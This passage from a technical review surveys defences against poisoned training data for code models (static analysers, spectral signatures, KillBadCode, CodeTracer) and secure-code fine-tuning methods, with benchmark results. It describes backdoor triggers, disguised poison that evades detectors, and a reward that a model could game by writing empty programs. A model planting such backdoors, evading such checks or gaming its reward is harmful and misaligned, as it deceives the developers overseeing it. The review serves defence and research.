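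### Reputation and duplicates

Collectors of public code often start with a popularity threshold. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, took Python files only from GitHub repositories with at least 100 stars. Rubel and colleagues quote a price of 2 dollars a star, so an attacker could pass that threshold for about 200 dollars. The threshold keeps out attackers who make no effort, but it also rejects good code that few people have starred. Ye, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Equivalent Transformations-Based Backdoor Attacks against Neural Code Models*, add that a project's reputation is no protection if an attacker contributes to one that is already popular.

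Removing duplicates works against an attacker who publishes many near-copies of a few files, as most of the early experiments did. It loses little legitimate code, because the filter keeps one copy from each group. But if an attacker copies a well-known file and changes one call, the filter may keep the altered version and discard the original, unless the developer sets it to prefer the older source. Some poison also remains effective without near-copies, as Rubel and colleagues found for three of the weaknesses they studied.

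### Static analysers

*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) tested Semgrep, an analyser that compares code with a list of unsafe patterns. The training set had 1,200 examples, each a plain-language task with a Python answer. The poisoned examples kept the original task but replaced the secure answer with an insecure one that did the same job. There was no trigger, so only the answer could reveal the poisoning.

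| Poisoned answers | Caught | Missed | Secure answers wrongly flagged | Poisoned share of flagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 91 | – |
| 60 | 35 | 25 | 80 | 30% |
| 120 | 73 | 47 | 62 | 54% |
| 240 | 149 | 91 | 38 | 80% |

Semgrep caught about 60% of the poison at every poisoning rate. Improta writes that detection improves as the rate rises, but the last column rises mainly because there is more poison to find.

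The proportion is far worse at the poisoning rates attackers use. Suppose a developer screens 80,000 files, 160 of them poisoned, with an analyser that catches 60% of the poisoned files and wrongly flags 7% of the rest. It catches 96 poisoned files and rejects about 5,600 clean ones, or 58 for each poisoned file caught. The real number might be lower, because Improta's collection draws heavily on security tests, where secure and insecure answers look alike. A developer with plenty of data can do without 7% of it, but the losses would fall mostly on code that handles databases, passwords and web pages, where the model most needs secure examples. The developer might then have to add examples written to teach secure code.

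Analysers miss poisoned files much more often when the insecure code is disguised. Gao and colleagues ran CodeQL on poisoned files that taught unsafe template rendering. It missed 53% of the files that showed the insecure call openly, all of those that hid it in documentation text, and 83% to 100% of those that CodeBreaker had disguised.

### Language models as reviewers

In Gao and colleagues' test on the same files, a language model missed 77% of the plain poison and 83% of the poison in documentation text, even though it can read such text and follow a disguised call. It missed slightly less, 64% and 67%, in two sets that CodeBreaker had disguised specifically to fool GPT models. Each set had only 20 poisoned files, so the difference is two or three files and may be chance, but heavily disguised code may also look suspicious in itself.

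The reviewer's task is hard because honest programmers write the same insecure lines. Gao and colleagues do not report how many honest files the reviewer rejected, so the amount of usable training data a developer would lose is unknown.

### Spectral signatures

Other detectors use the model's embeddings of the examples, also called representations. Spectral signatures, a method from image recognition, rely on the poisoned examples having something in common, such as a trigger, that sets their representations apart. The developer trains a model on the suspect data, records the representation $R(x_j)$ of each of the $m$ examples, and computes

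$$\bar R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}R(x_j),\qquad \tau_j=\big((R(x_j)-\bar R)\cdot v\big)^2$$

Subtracting the average $\bar R$ centres the representations. The unit vector $v$ is the direction in which the centred representations vary most (the top right singular vector). The score $\tau_j$ is the squared projection of example $j$'s centred representation onto $v$. The developer removes the examples with the highest scores, usually 1.5 times as many as they expect to be poisoned.

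Suppose a model represents each program by two numbers. Five clean programs are at (1, 2), (2, 1), (2, 3), (3, 2) and (2, 2), and a poisoned one is at (8, 2). The average is (3, 2), so the centred values are (−2, 0), (−1, −1), (−1, 1), (0, 0), (−1, 0) and (5, 0). They vary most in the first number, so $v=(1,0)$ and the scores are 4, 1, 1, 0, 1 and 25. A developer who expects one poisoned program and removes 1.5 times that number, rounded up to 2, removes the poisoned program and the clean one that scored 4.

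The method fails if clean programs differ more from each other than from the poisoned ones. In the next example, the first number depends mostly on a program's length.

| Program | Centred representation | Score, main direction | Score, two directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (−4, −1) | 16 | 17 |
| Honest | (−2, −1) | 4 | 5 |
| Honest | (0, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Honest | (2, −1) | 4 | 5 |
| Honest | (4, −1) | 16 | 17 |
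| Poisoned | (0, 5) | 0 | 25 |

The squares of the first number add up to 40 and those of the second to 30, so the main direction is length. Using only that direction, the developer would remove the shortest and longest programs. Adding each program's squared projection onto the second direction gives the poisoned program the highest score. Researchers who adapted the method to code therefore used ten directions instead of one.

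### Tuning the method for code

In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025) examined whether ten is the right number. They poisoned models that summarise Python functions in plain language, so that the models described any function containing the trigger as safe. Before the defence was applied, every attack had an ASR of 100%, even with 1% of the training data poisoned.

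They tried 28 settings, varying the number of directions, the model that supplied the representations and the share of data removed. The table gives the ASR after removal and retraining, first with the usual setting and then with the best one they found.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same useless line of code each time | 0% / 0% | 98.25% / 28.07% | 100% / 42.11% |
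| Varying useless lines | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4.29% | 100% / 99.02% |
| Names adapted to each program | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 38.95% / 13.68% |

At a 1% poisoning rate, the usual setting already stopped all three attacks. The average remaining attack success rate at that poisoning rate was 10.8% with ten or more directions and 97.8% with three or fewer. At higher poisoning rates, fewer directions did slightly better, but the difference was within the margin of error.

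These results are best cases, because the researchers chose the settings after seeing which ones worked. A developer doesn't know the poisoning rate. Le and colleagues suggest looking for a model that does surprisingly well on test data from the same source, since heavy poisoning makes many of the expected answers identical and easy to predict. At 10% poisoning, the score on this test data rose from 17.69 to about 26, but at 1% the change was too small to notice.

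The settings in the search removed 10% or 15% of the data. If 1% of the data is poisoned, at least nine in ten of the removed examples are clean, even when the method removes every poisoned one.

The results were also worse on Qwen2.5-Coder, the newest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters. With 1% of the data poisoned, the best setting left ASRs of 12.5%, 50% and 100% for the three triggers. These percentages are so round that they probably come from very few test prompts. Le and colleagues tested only summaries, so it is not yet known how well the tuned method protects models that write code.

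### Poison that leaves no statistical trace

Improta tested whether spectral signatures could detect poisoned examples that had no trigger, using three small, older models. The method never caught more than 28% of them, and when it caught that many, 86% of the examples it flagged were clean. It still flagged 10% of the examples when the data contained no poison, which is unavoidable if it always removes a fixed share.

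Activation clustering, a related method, sorts training examples into two groups by their activity in the model's last hidden layer and treats one group as poisoned. It was even less stable, with one version flagging 61% of the examples in entirely clean data and another flagging 1%. Both methods depend on the poisoned examples having something unusual in common, and these examples shared only ordinary mistakes. Ye and colleagues found that four such detectors missed most poisoned code even when it had a trigger, in this case an unusual but valid coding style.

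### Searching for the trigger itself

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me Your Code! Kill Code Poisoning*, built a detector called KillBadCode that looks for tokens that don't belong. It starts with a very simple language model, which predicts each token from the three before it and learns from about 2,000 clean snippets. The detector then deletes every token of the suspect code in turn and records how much easier the rest becomes to predict:

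$$\Delta(t)=\sum_{s}\ \sum_{i:\,s_i=t}\max\big(0,\ e(s)-e(s_{-i})\big)$$

Here $e(s)$ is the simple model's average loss on snippet $s$, and $s_{-i}$ is the snippet without its token at position $i$. The sum includes every improvement from deleting token $t$ anywhere in the dataset. KillBadCode treats the ten tokens with the highest sums as parts of a trigger and removes every example that contains any of them.

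Adding up the reductions in loss across the dataset is essential. A rare but harmless name might lower the loss by 0.5 in the one file where it occurs, while a trigger lowers it by only 0.1 per file. If the trigger occurs in 200 files, its total is 20, far above the name's 0.5.

KillBadCode found every poisoned example in all 20 tests, which covered five kinds of trigger and four tasks, such as finding defects and repairing bugs. Spectral signatures caught an average of 1% to 26% of the poisoned examples, depending on the task, though Le and colleagues' results suggest that other settings might have worked better. KillBadCode took 5 to 43 minutes, while spectral signatures took up to a day because they require training a full model first.

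The abstract reports that 8.30% of clean examples were wrongly rejected on average, but the detailed results average about 7%, ranging from 0.5% to 23%. With 1% of the data poisoned, a 7% rate means losing about seven clean examples for every poisoned one. The paper also reports that, on average for each task, 90% to 98% of the rejected examples were poisoned, which would require about half the data to be poisoned. Losing these clean examples did little harm. After the clean-up, a defect-detection model was as accurate as before, and the attack's success rate fell from 99.24% to 33.53%, close to the 30.82% for a model trained only on clean data.

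KillBadCode performed worse with a more capable language model. With CodeLlama in place of the simple model, it rejected 93% of the clean examples, because a model that uses the whole snippet as context gives a single odd token a higher probability. Splitting the code into coarser tokens also weakened the detector, reducing the share of poisoned examples it caught from 100% to 8%.

KillBadCode doesn't work on triggers in comments, so it would miss those used with CodeBreaker. It also can't detect poisoned examples that have no trigger. An attacker could choose a very common word as the trigger, but Sun and colleagues found that this weakens the attack. The word "get" appears in 61% of the Python examples they used for code search, and nearly all of those are clean, so the poisoned ones have less effect.

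### Checking what customers upload

A provider of a fine-tuning service also has to look for examples that teach a model to comply with harmful requests, which it can do automatically before training starts. When OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in 2023, it said that it screened uploads with GPT-4 and with its moderation classifier, which scores text for categories such as violence.

These checks are well suited to openly harmful examples, such as the 300 that Tian and colleagues used to remove refusals. But data that looks harmless has passed such checks and still made a model behave harmfully. A text classifier would find little to flag in the insecure-code examples that caused emergent misalignment. An analyser might find some of the flaws, but a provider that rejected every upload containing insecure code would also turn away companies whose programs contain common security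 mistakes.

A stricter filter for harmful topics would mostly hurt security professionals, who need training material about malware. A provider has an advantage over a collector of public code because it knows who uploaded the data and can test the fine-tuned model before the customer can use it.

### Tracing a bad completion with CodeTracer

If poisoned data gets past screening, someone may eventually notice a suspicious code suggestion. In July 2026, Gao and colleagues presented CodeTracer, a method for finding the training files that caused such a suggestion. It needs the prompt, the bad completion and the fine-tuning data, but no records from the training run.

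Suppose the small lender's programmer reports that an assistant suggested unsafe template rendering. In the first stage, GPT-4.1 turns the report into a "fingerprint", a structured description of the weakness. The fingerprint includes the insecure snippet, a simplified version, an explanation of the danger, and other ways of writing the same code.

The second stage narrows the search. CodeTracer splits every training file $d$ into functions $d_1,\dots,d_n$ and uses UniXcoder, a model that turns code into vectors, to compare each function with the insecure snippet $\hat c$:

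$$H(\hat c,d)=\max_{1\le i\le n}\ \mathrm{sim}\big(f(\hat c),f(d_i)\big)$$

Here $f$ gives the vector for a piece of code, and sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Taking the maximum prevents harmless code from hiding a harmful function. If a file's three functions have similarities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the file scores 0.9, while an average would give it 0.47. CodeTracer keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.

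In the third stage, GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

Gao and colleagues fine-tuned CodeGen models on 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones, or 140 for TrojanPuzzle, which needs several variants of each file. They tried eight attacks with each of the three weaknesses from the CodeBreaker study. They report a false negative rate (the share of poisoned files that CodeTracer missed) below 0.03, although the highest values in their results are exactly 0.03. The attack success rate ranged from 17% to 89% before they removed the traced files and was at most 3% afterward. Each case took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33.

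At that price per file, having GPT-4.1 read all 80,000 would cost only about $53. But a reviewer doesn't have the fingerprint before an attack. When Gao and colleagues left it out of CodeTracer, the tool missed 31% to 51% of the poisoned files. The ten rival methods did much worse than the full version, but several come from other settings, such as tracing the documents behind a chatbot's answer, so they are weak baselines.

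The method also caught most of the poison when the researchers tried to evade it. It missed 5% when they padded harmful functions with irrelevant code, and 2% when they added comments meant to mislead the reviewing model. With 8 million clean files instead of 80,000, it missed at most 2%.

### Where tracing falls short

CodeTracer can be used only after someone reports a bad completion, and programmers may well overlook one, as Yan and colleagues' laboratory study suggests. An attacker could also report invented completions to get harmless files removed. Gao and colleagues recommend having a person check the reports.

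The investigator must also have all the fine-tuning data. A provider that trained its own model can keep this data, but someone who downloads a poisoned model from a stranger usually can't get it and has to examine the finished model instead. Gao and colleagues also assume that the model was clean before fine-tuning, so their tests don't cover poison planted in pretraining. Even after finding the files responsible, the developer has to fine-tune again, because deleting a file doesn't change a model that has already learned from it.

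Each search can return at most 500 files with the standard setting. That was plenty for 20 poisoned files, but Schuster and colleagues' attack used 800, so an investigator would have to raise the limit or repeat the search.

CodeTracer wrongly flagged between 25 and 72 clean files in each test, a tiny share of the total. But except in the TrojanPuzzle tests, there were only about 20 poisoned files to find, so more than half of the flagged files were clean. Removing 72 of 80,000 files from the training data does a model no harm, but it would be unfair to treat the people who wrote those files as attackers.

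Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* also notes that all three test weaknesses are common in honest code. A low error rate therefore means little unless the clean files include enough code that resembles the poison. CodeTracer compares what code does, so it can't distinguish a certificate check disabled by a careless programmer from one disabled by an attacker. To tell them apart, an investigator would need other evidence, such as who published the file and whether the same account published similar ones.

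## Safety fine-tuning that teaches a model to write secure code

Screening can remove poisoned files, but a model trained only on unpoisoned files still writes insecure code, because honest programmers publish so much of it. Developers can fine-tune a model to write secure code more often. The size of the improvement depends on how insecure the model's code was before fine-tuning.

### How often models write insecure code without an attack

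Estimates of how often models write insecure code vary a lot with the size of the task. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 models from seven families on 119 short tasks in five programming languages. For each task, the model had to write a single function from a prompt that didn't mention security. Each program was run on ordinary tests and on an input designed to exploit the weakness that the task was likely to produce. Among the newest flagship models, the share of programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the security test ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

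In every family, the newest models write working, secure code more often than the oldest did. But while the share of programs from Google's flagship models that worked rose from 69% to 94%, the share that worked but were insecure fell by less than 3 percentage points. Old weaknesses can also return in newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheaper counterpart to GPT-5.6 Sol, is less secure than GPT-5 mini on most of the 16 types of weakness that cause the most trouble.

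Larger programs can be attacked in more ways. *BAXBENCH* (2025) tests models on 392 tasks that ask for the server side of a web application, and runs real exploits against the finished programs. About half of the working programs could be exploited, and the best model of the time wrote a program that was both correct and secure in 35% of cases.

The hardest recent test is *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, or LSCBench. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) removed the code that contained 150 real vulnerabilities and asked six coding agents to write it again, with instructions that described what the code should do but didn't mention security. Depending on the agent, 73.6% to 91.3% of the solutions worked, but only 16.4% (Kimi-K3) to 25.1% (Claude Fable 5) both worked and were secure.

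Of GPT-5.6 Sol's solutions, 89.1% worked and 24.7% both worked and were secure, so about 72% of the working ones contained the vulnerability. The same model had the best result on the short tasks, so the difference comes from the tests. The short tasks need about 10 lines of code, whereas even the smallest tasks in LSCBench replace an average of 155 lines. Wu and colleagues also chose places where programmers had already made a security mistake, and favoured large projects and complicated fixes. It therefore doesn't follow from their results that three quarters of everyday model-written code is vulnerable.

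Several of the researchers work on Alibaba's Qwen models, and Qwen3.8-Max helped write the tests and instructions. It scored 22.0%, in the middle of the range, so there is no obvious sign that this gave it an advantage.

Agents avoided some weaknesses far more often than others. Across the six agents, 34.3% of the solutions to memory-safety tasks were working and secure, compared with 0.7% for tasks where the program could reveal information it should withhold. Careful programmers habitually check the length of a list, which helps prevent memory errors. But the instructions don't specify which data a web page may show, so the agent has to consider how people might misuse the finished program.

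A user could easily miss the vulnerability in one of Kimi-K3's solutions. The agent had to rebuild a component that imports uploaded files written in YAML, a text format for structured data. It wrote 207 lines, tested them itself, and found and fixed a bug with damaged files. The code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four security tests because the agent had used the YAML library's default reader, which lets an uploaded file create arbitrary objects inside the program. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used the library's safe reader.

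### What a one-sentence reminder achieves

Wu and colleagues repeated the test on four agents, adding one sentence to each task to request working code free of plausible vulnerabilities.

| Agent | Working, without reminder | Working, with reminder | Working and secure, without reminder | Working and secure, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.1% | 87.6% | 24.7% | 46.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 87.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 38.2% |
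| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.3% | 91.8% | 22.0% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 73.6% | 70.4% | 18.0% | 19.1% |

Three of the four agents can evidently write secure code more often than they do by default. To be worth the effort, safety fine-tuning should therefore do better than a reminder, which requires no training. The reminder hardly helped with withheld information, though, and most solutions were still insecure or didn't work.

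Reminding a model in the prompt to write secure code used to help much less than it does now. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* (He, Vero and colleagues, 2024) found that such reminders made no significant difference to the models of that time. Those models needed training, and the main training methods date from the same period.

### Where the training pairs come from

A security fix provides a ready-made training example because the code before and after it does the same job and differs mainly in the weakness. In one of He and colleagues' examples, a function creates a 1,024-bit encryption key, which is too short to be safe. The fixed version changes only the key length, to 2,048 bits.

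To find security fixes, Jingxuan He and colleagues started from 145 million commits, the saved changes to projects on GitHub. They kept those whose description contained words associated with a security fix and which changed no more than 40 lines in two files. That left about 150,000 commits, of which CodeQL could process 25,000. In only 1,211 of these did CodeQL report a weakness before the change and none after it. After balancing and cleaning the set, the researchers had 465 pairs of code from before and after a fix. GPT-4 wrote a request for each pair that described the function without mentioning security.

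The second check matters because a commit that fixes a vulnerability often changes other things too. If the training set labels every old version as insecure and every new one as secure, the model also learns from renamed variables and unrelated features. An earlier set, made for a method called SVEN, avoided this through manual inspection but covered only nine CWEs and two languages. The set that He and colleagues built also includes SVEN's 803 pairs.

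Developers can also repair insecure code themselves. Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Insecure Coding Habits Die Hard*, used handwritten rules to repair 37,540 C programs that CodeQL had flagged, for example by adding a check that a request for memory had succeeded. The number of reported weaknesses fell from 129,441 to 6,122, and CodeQL reported none in 33,975 of the repaired programs. This method gives far more training data than searching for fixes, but the rules match patterns in the text, so a rule could release memory in the wrong place and break a program or add a new weakness. CodeQL might not detect the problem.

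Developers can generate the insecure code as well. ProSec (Xu et al., 2024) has a language model invent programming tasks likely to elicit code with a given weakness, then pairs the insecure answers with repaired ones. The insecure answers can come from the model being trained, so the training addresses that model's own mistakes.

### SVEN's prefixes

He and Vechev's SVEN (2023) was designed for completion models. It leaves the model's weights alone and trains a prefix, a short series of vectors that the model processes before the programmer's code. One prefix steers the model towards secure code and another towards insecure code, and programmers get the secure one. Training minimises three losses together:

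$$L=L_{\text{LM}}+w_{\text{con}}L_{\text{con}}+w_{\text{KL}}L_{\text{KL}}$$

$L_{\text{LM}}$ is the usual next-token loss, but it counts only the tokens that the security fix changed. With the secure prefix, it makes the tokens of the fixed version more likely.

The contrastive loss, $L_{\text{con}}$, compares the two prefixes. If a secure token has probability $p_s$ with the secure prefix and $p_v$ with the insecure one, its contribution is

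$$-\log\frac{p_s}{p_s+p_v}$$

With $p_s=0.6$ and $p_v=0.2$, this is 0.29. If both are 0.6, it is 0.69, because the prefixes then make no difference to the token.

$L_{\text{KL}}$ applies to the rest of the program and penalises any change from the original model's probabilities, so that the prefix doesn't damage the model's ordinary programming ability.

The last loss, weighted by $w_{\text{KL}}$, works against the other two. He et al. adapted SVEN to two instruction-tuned models and tried eight values of $w_{\text{KL}}$, from 0.2 to 25.6. With the values that made their code more secure, the models tended to solve fewer programming problems, and no value was best for both.

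### How SafeCoder learns from both versions

SafeCoder, He and colleagues' own method, trains the model itself during instruction tuning. Each security example consists of a request, a secure answer and an insecure answer. The loss on the secure answer is

$$L_{\text{sec}}=-\sum_t m_t\log p(s_t)$$

and the loss on the insecure answer, called an unlikelihood loss, is

$$L_{\text{vul}}=-\sum_t m'_t\log\big(1-p(v_t)\big)$$

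Here $p(s_t)$ is the model's probability for token $t$ of the secure answer, given the request and the tokens before it, and $p(v_t)$ is the corresponding probability for the insecure answer. The masks $m_t$ and $m'_t$ are 1 for tokens that differ between the two answers and 0 for the rest.

If the key length in the earlier example is a single token and the model gives the insecure length a probability of 0.8, the unlikelihood loss is $-\ln(1-0.8)\approx1.61$. At a probability of 0.1, it is $-\ln(1-0.1)\approx0.11$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the token's raw score equals the token's probability, so it falls from 0.8 to 0.1 as the model becomes less likely to choose the insecure length. The model learns which token to put in its place from the secure answer, because the unlikelihood loss doesn't specify one.

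The masks are necessary because the two answers are mostly the same. On average, only about 9% of the tokens differ. Suppose training counted every token, and consider one that comes before the first difference. The secure answer would make it more likely and the insecure answer would make it less likely, with a combined loss of

$$-\log p-\log(1-p)$$

This loss is smallest at $p=0.5$, so training would push the model's probabilities toward 0.5 even for code that is correct in both versions. When He and colleagues removed the masks, the share of secure programs fell from 92.1% to 79.9% for one model and from 90.9% to 80.3% for another. Pass@1 didn't fall, perhaps because the ordinary training examples offset the harm.

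Removing the unlikelihood loss also made the code less secure, by 5.1 and 11.9 percentage points. The researchers give the second figure as 10.6, which doesn't match their results. Training only on SVEN's older pairs reduced security more than either change, by 18.0 and 21.7 points. The wider range of examples therefore seems to have contributed more than the details of the loss.

SafeCoder mixes the security examples with ordinary requests and answers, which outnumber them by 5 or 12 to 1, so the model also trains on other tasks. It has no penalty for drifting from the original model. It repeats examples of rare combinations of weakness and programming language several times in the training set, since the model would otherwise see too few of them.

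The table compares ordinary instruction tuning with the same training plus SafeCoder. The security results come from CodeQL checks of programs written for 60 test scenarios, and the pass@1 scores come from HumanEval.

| Model | Secure, ordinary tuning | Secure, with SafeCoder | Pass@1, ordinary tuning | Pass@1, with SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, 1 billion parameters | 62.9% | 92.1% | 20.4% | 19.4% |
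| StarCoder, 3 billion | 68.3% | 93.0% | 30.7% | 28.0% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 66.6% | 91.2% | 36.8% | 35.9% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 69.9% | 90.9% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 59.2% | 89.2% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Mistral, 7 billion | 63.1% | 89.6% | 35.2% | 33.7% |

He and colleagues say the extra security doesn't reduce coding ability, which is nearly true. Pass@1 on HumanEval fell for all six models, by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while the average on MBPP, the other set of short Python tasks, rose slightly. All six models are far weaker than current ones, and the study doesn't cover models that have already been instruction-tuned.

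### Prompt tuning and prefix tuning compared

Chae and colleagues used their repaired C programs to compare prompt tuning and prefix tuning. Both methods keep the model's original weights fixed and train only added vectors, which make up less than 1% of its parameters. Prompt tuning places ten trained vectors before the request, as if they were extra tokens. Prefix tuning, which SVEN also uses, adds trained vectors in every layer of the model.

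They gave four open models 68 tasks designed to provoke insecure code. The table shows how many programs compiled, and how many of those had no weakness that CodeQL could find.

| Model | Original | Prompt tuning | Prefix tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 16 billion parameters | 22 secure of 39 compiled | 25 of 39 | 21 of 36 |
| CodeGen, 6 billion | 10 of 21 | 27 of 38 | 18 of 35 |
| StarCoder2, 7 billion | 19 of 35 | 26 of 30 | 43 of 54 |
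| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 20 of 32 | 36 of 52 | 36 of 51 |

Which tuning method did better on the larger StarCoder2 model depends on the measure. After prompt tuning, 87% of the programs that compiled were secure, compared with 80% after prefix tuning. But prefix tuning produced 43 secure programs and prompt tuning only 26, because so much of the prompt-tuned model's code didn't compile. SafeCoder's security scores also leave out programs that don't compile, so they could hide a similar problem.

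Neither method was best for every model, and the largest model barely improved. Chae and colleagues suggest that it needed more training data or different settings. They report that their best model still produced vulnerable code in 25 of the 68 cases, but 14 of those 25 programs failed to compile. The study has no functional tests, so some of the "secure" programs may not do what the task asked.

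### Training on preferences between whole programs

ProSec uses preference training to teach a model to prefer the repaired answer to the insecure one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the most common method of this kind, has the loss

$$L_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y^+\mid x)}{p_0(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{p(y^-\mid x)}{p_0(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

$y^+$ is the preferred program for request $x$, and $y^-$ is the other one. The model in training assigns them probabilities $p$, and the original model assigns them $p_0$. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the model responds to the preference.

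Before training, both ratios are 1 and the loss is $\ln2\approx0.69$. With $\beta=0.1$, doubling the secure program's probability and halving the insecure one's lowers the loss to 0.63. Halving the secure program's probability and dividing the insecure one's by eight gives the same loss, because the loss depends only on the secure program's ratio divided by the insecure one's, which is 4 in both cases. Training can therefore lower the DPO loss while making the model *less* likely to write the secure program, with the lost probability going to other programs that may not work. SafeCoder's loss on the secure tokens prevents this.

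In *Tuning LLM in secure code generation*, Shaikhelislamov, Varetsa and colleagues (2025) applied DPO to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. They trained mainly on a general collection of correct and faulty programs, and also tried 45,748 pairs from a vulnerability database. Pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 84.8% to 86.6%, or only three more problems. On tasks that earlier models had got wrong, the share of programs that the static analyser Svace flagged as faulty fell from 30.6% to 24.2%.

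Most of this improvement seems to come from a drop in ordinary errors. When the researchers measured vulnerabilities separately, the share of vulnerable programs fell from 41.0% to 38.3% in C, stayed at 53.3% in Java and rose from 36.4% to 42.6% in PHP. The average over eight languages was almost the same before (36.4%) and after (36.5%). Training a model to prefer good code in general therefore does not replace training it on examples that isolate the security weakness, as ProSec's pairs are meant to do.

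### Reasoning about security and rewarding it

Training on pairs of programs teaches a model particular choices, but a model that reasons about a request could in principle notice a danger that no pair covers. PurpCode, which Liu, Diwan and colleagues published in 2025, first trains a model to apply written security rules in its reasoning before it answers. It then uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that are safe and useful. The method also covers requests for help with attacks, so it combines secure coding with refusal training.

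With reinforcement learning, the developer no longer needs a correct answer for every request, but has to find a reward that the model can't earn by cheating. *SecureCodeRL* (2026) proposes a weighted sum:

$$R=0.6\,R_{\text{func}}+0.4\,R_{\text{sec}}$$

In the strict version, $R_{\text{func}}$ is the share of tests that the program passes. $R_{\text{sec}}$ is 1 if the analyser Bandit reports nothing and falls with each finding. A working and secure program earns 1.0. An empty program fails every test but contains nothing for Bandit to report, so it earns 0.4. A program that passes half the tests and gets the lowest security score earns 0.3. A model that is still learning a hard task could therefore earn more by writing an empty program than by writing a partly working one.

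*SecureCodeRL* adds partial credit for programs that come close to working, because a model that fails every test would otherwise get no guidance. In its pilot, Bandit reported no problems in any of the programs, so the security part of the reward was the same for all of them and the pilot provides no evidence about security.

*Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) describes SecCoderX, which discourages a model from avoiding vulnerabilities by writing an empty program. A separate model checks each new answer for vulnerabilities, and the reward also depends on how the answer compares with the program the model wrote for the same request before this training. A secure answer earns the full reward only if it preserves the structure of that earlier program, and the model loses reward if the answer is much shorter.

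Rewarding the model for keeping the length and structure of the earlier program saves the developer from writing tests for every request, but a program that matches on both can still behave differently. If the earlier program was wrong, the reward also encourages the model to keep the mistake. Some vulnerabilities result from the structure itself, so the right fix may be a redesign that this reward discourages.

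### Do the gains hold for other weaknesses and languages?

SafeCoder did little to prevent types of weakness missing from its training data. The table shows the share of programs that were secure for these types.

| Model | Ordinary tuning | With SafeCoder |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder, 1 billion parameters | 61.4% | 57.4% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | 63.3% | 62.8% |
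| Mistral, 7 billion | 57.7% | 67.4% |

Only Mistral improved noticeably. The models seem to have learned particular fixes rather than a general habit of writing secure code. A developer could train on more fixes, but such examples work best for mistakes that show up in a few changed tokens. The weaknesses that agents hardly ever avoided in LSCBench depend on unstated rules about who may see what, and the right answer differs between programs.

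He and colleagues tested every combination of weakness and language in their own training data, so the main results can't show whether a fix learned in one language carries over to another. Santos de Moura and colleagues' tests give reason to doubt that it does. Working programs that check a digital signature were insecure 73% of the time in Go and 4% in Python. The Go programs accepted signatures made with any of several algorithms. The Python library requires the programmer to name an algorithm before it reads the signed data, so nearly every Python program named one. In this case, better libraries in the other languages might improve security more than any amount of training.

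In the same study, nearly all the models copy outside text into a log file without removing line breaks, which lets an attacker forge entries. Most also copy outside text into the headers of web responses without removing line breaks. These two weaknesses would be good tests for any new training method, since even the newest models have hardly improved on them.

### A second analyser, and whole projects

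He et al. and Chae et al. both used the analyser CodeQL to select their training data and to judge the results, so their scores leave out whatever CodeQL misses. Santos de Moura et al. cite an older test on code from GitHub's Copilot, in which CodeQL found the expected weakness in 18% of the programs and people found it in 74%. If training removed only the weaknesses that CodeQL detected, 56% of the programs would still be insecure, but they would get a perfect score from CodeQL. The newer benchmarks avoid this problem by running the programs and attacking them. A fair test of SafeCoder or prefix tuning would also run and attack the programs.

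SafeCoder measures security on one set of tasks and pass@1, the rate of working code, on another. CodeLlama wrote secure code 91.2% of the time and working code 35.9% of the time. Even if both rates held for the same tasks, the share of programs that were both secure and working could be anywhere from 27% to 36%. Applying both kinds of test to the same programs would measure that share directly.

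The training studies also use short programs, whereas agents now write whole projects. LSCBench sets three tasks for each vulnerability: filling in a function, writing a complete file and rebuilding a larger part of the project. Fewer solutions worked on the larger tasks, but the share that both worked and were secure was at least as high on the largest tasks as on the smallest. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on the largest tasks, where nearly a third of its solutions worked and were secure. Wu and colleagues suggest that when an agent fills a gap in existing code, the surrounding code leads it to recreate the original, vulnerable design, while an agent that starts afresh can choose a better one.

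Even the best agent secured all three versions of only 12% of the vulnerabilities, so one secure answer doesn't show that an agent has learned to avoid a weakness consistently. A fine-tuned model could likewise write secure code in a short test and insecure code in a real project.

One model may secure a task that another doesn't. The best agent alone secured 25.1% of the LSCBench tasks, but 44% were secured by at least one of the six agents. The 44% is the most a developer could reach by choosing between the agents' answers, because it assumes that someone can tell which answer is secure.

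### Careless models and deliberately poisoned ones

The models studied by He and colleagues, Chae and colleagues, and Shaikhelislamov and colleagues had learned insecure coding patterns from ordinary public code. Nobody had planted a backdoor in them, so the results can't show whether secure-code training would remove one.

Tran and colleagues tried fine-tuning for secure code on the poisoned models in *Poison with Style*. The backdoor largely survived, except when SVEN's prefix also broke much of the code.

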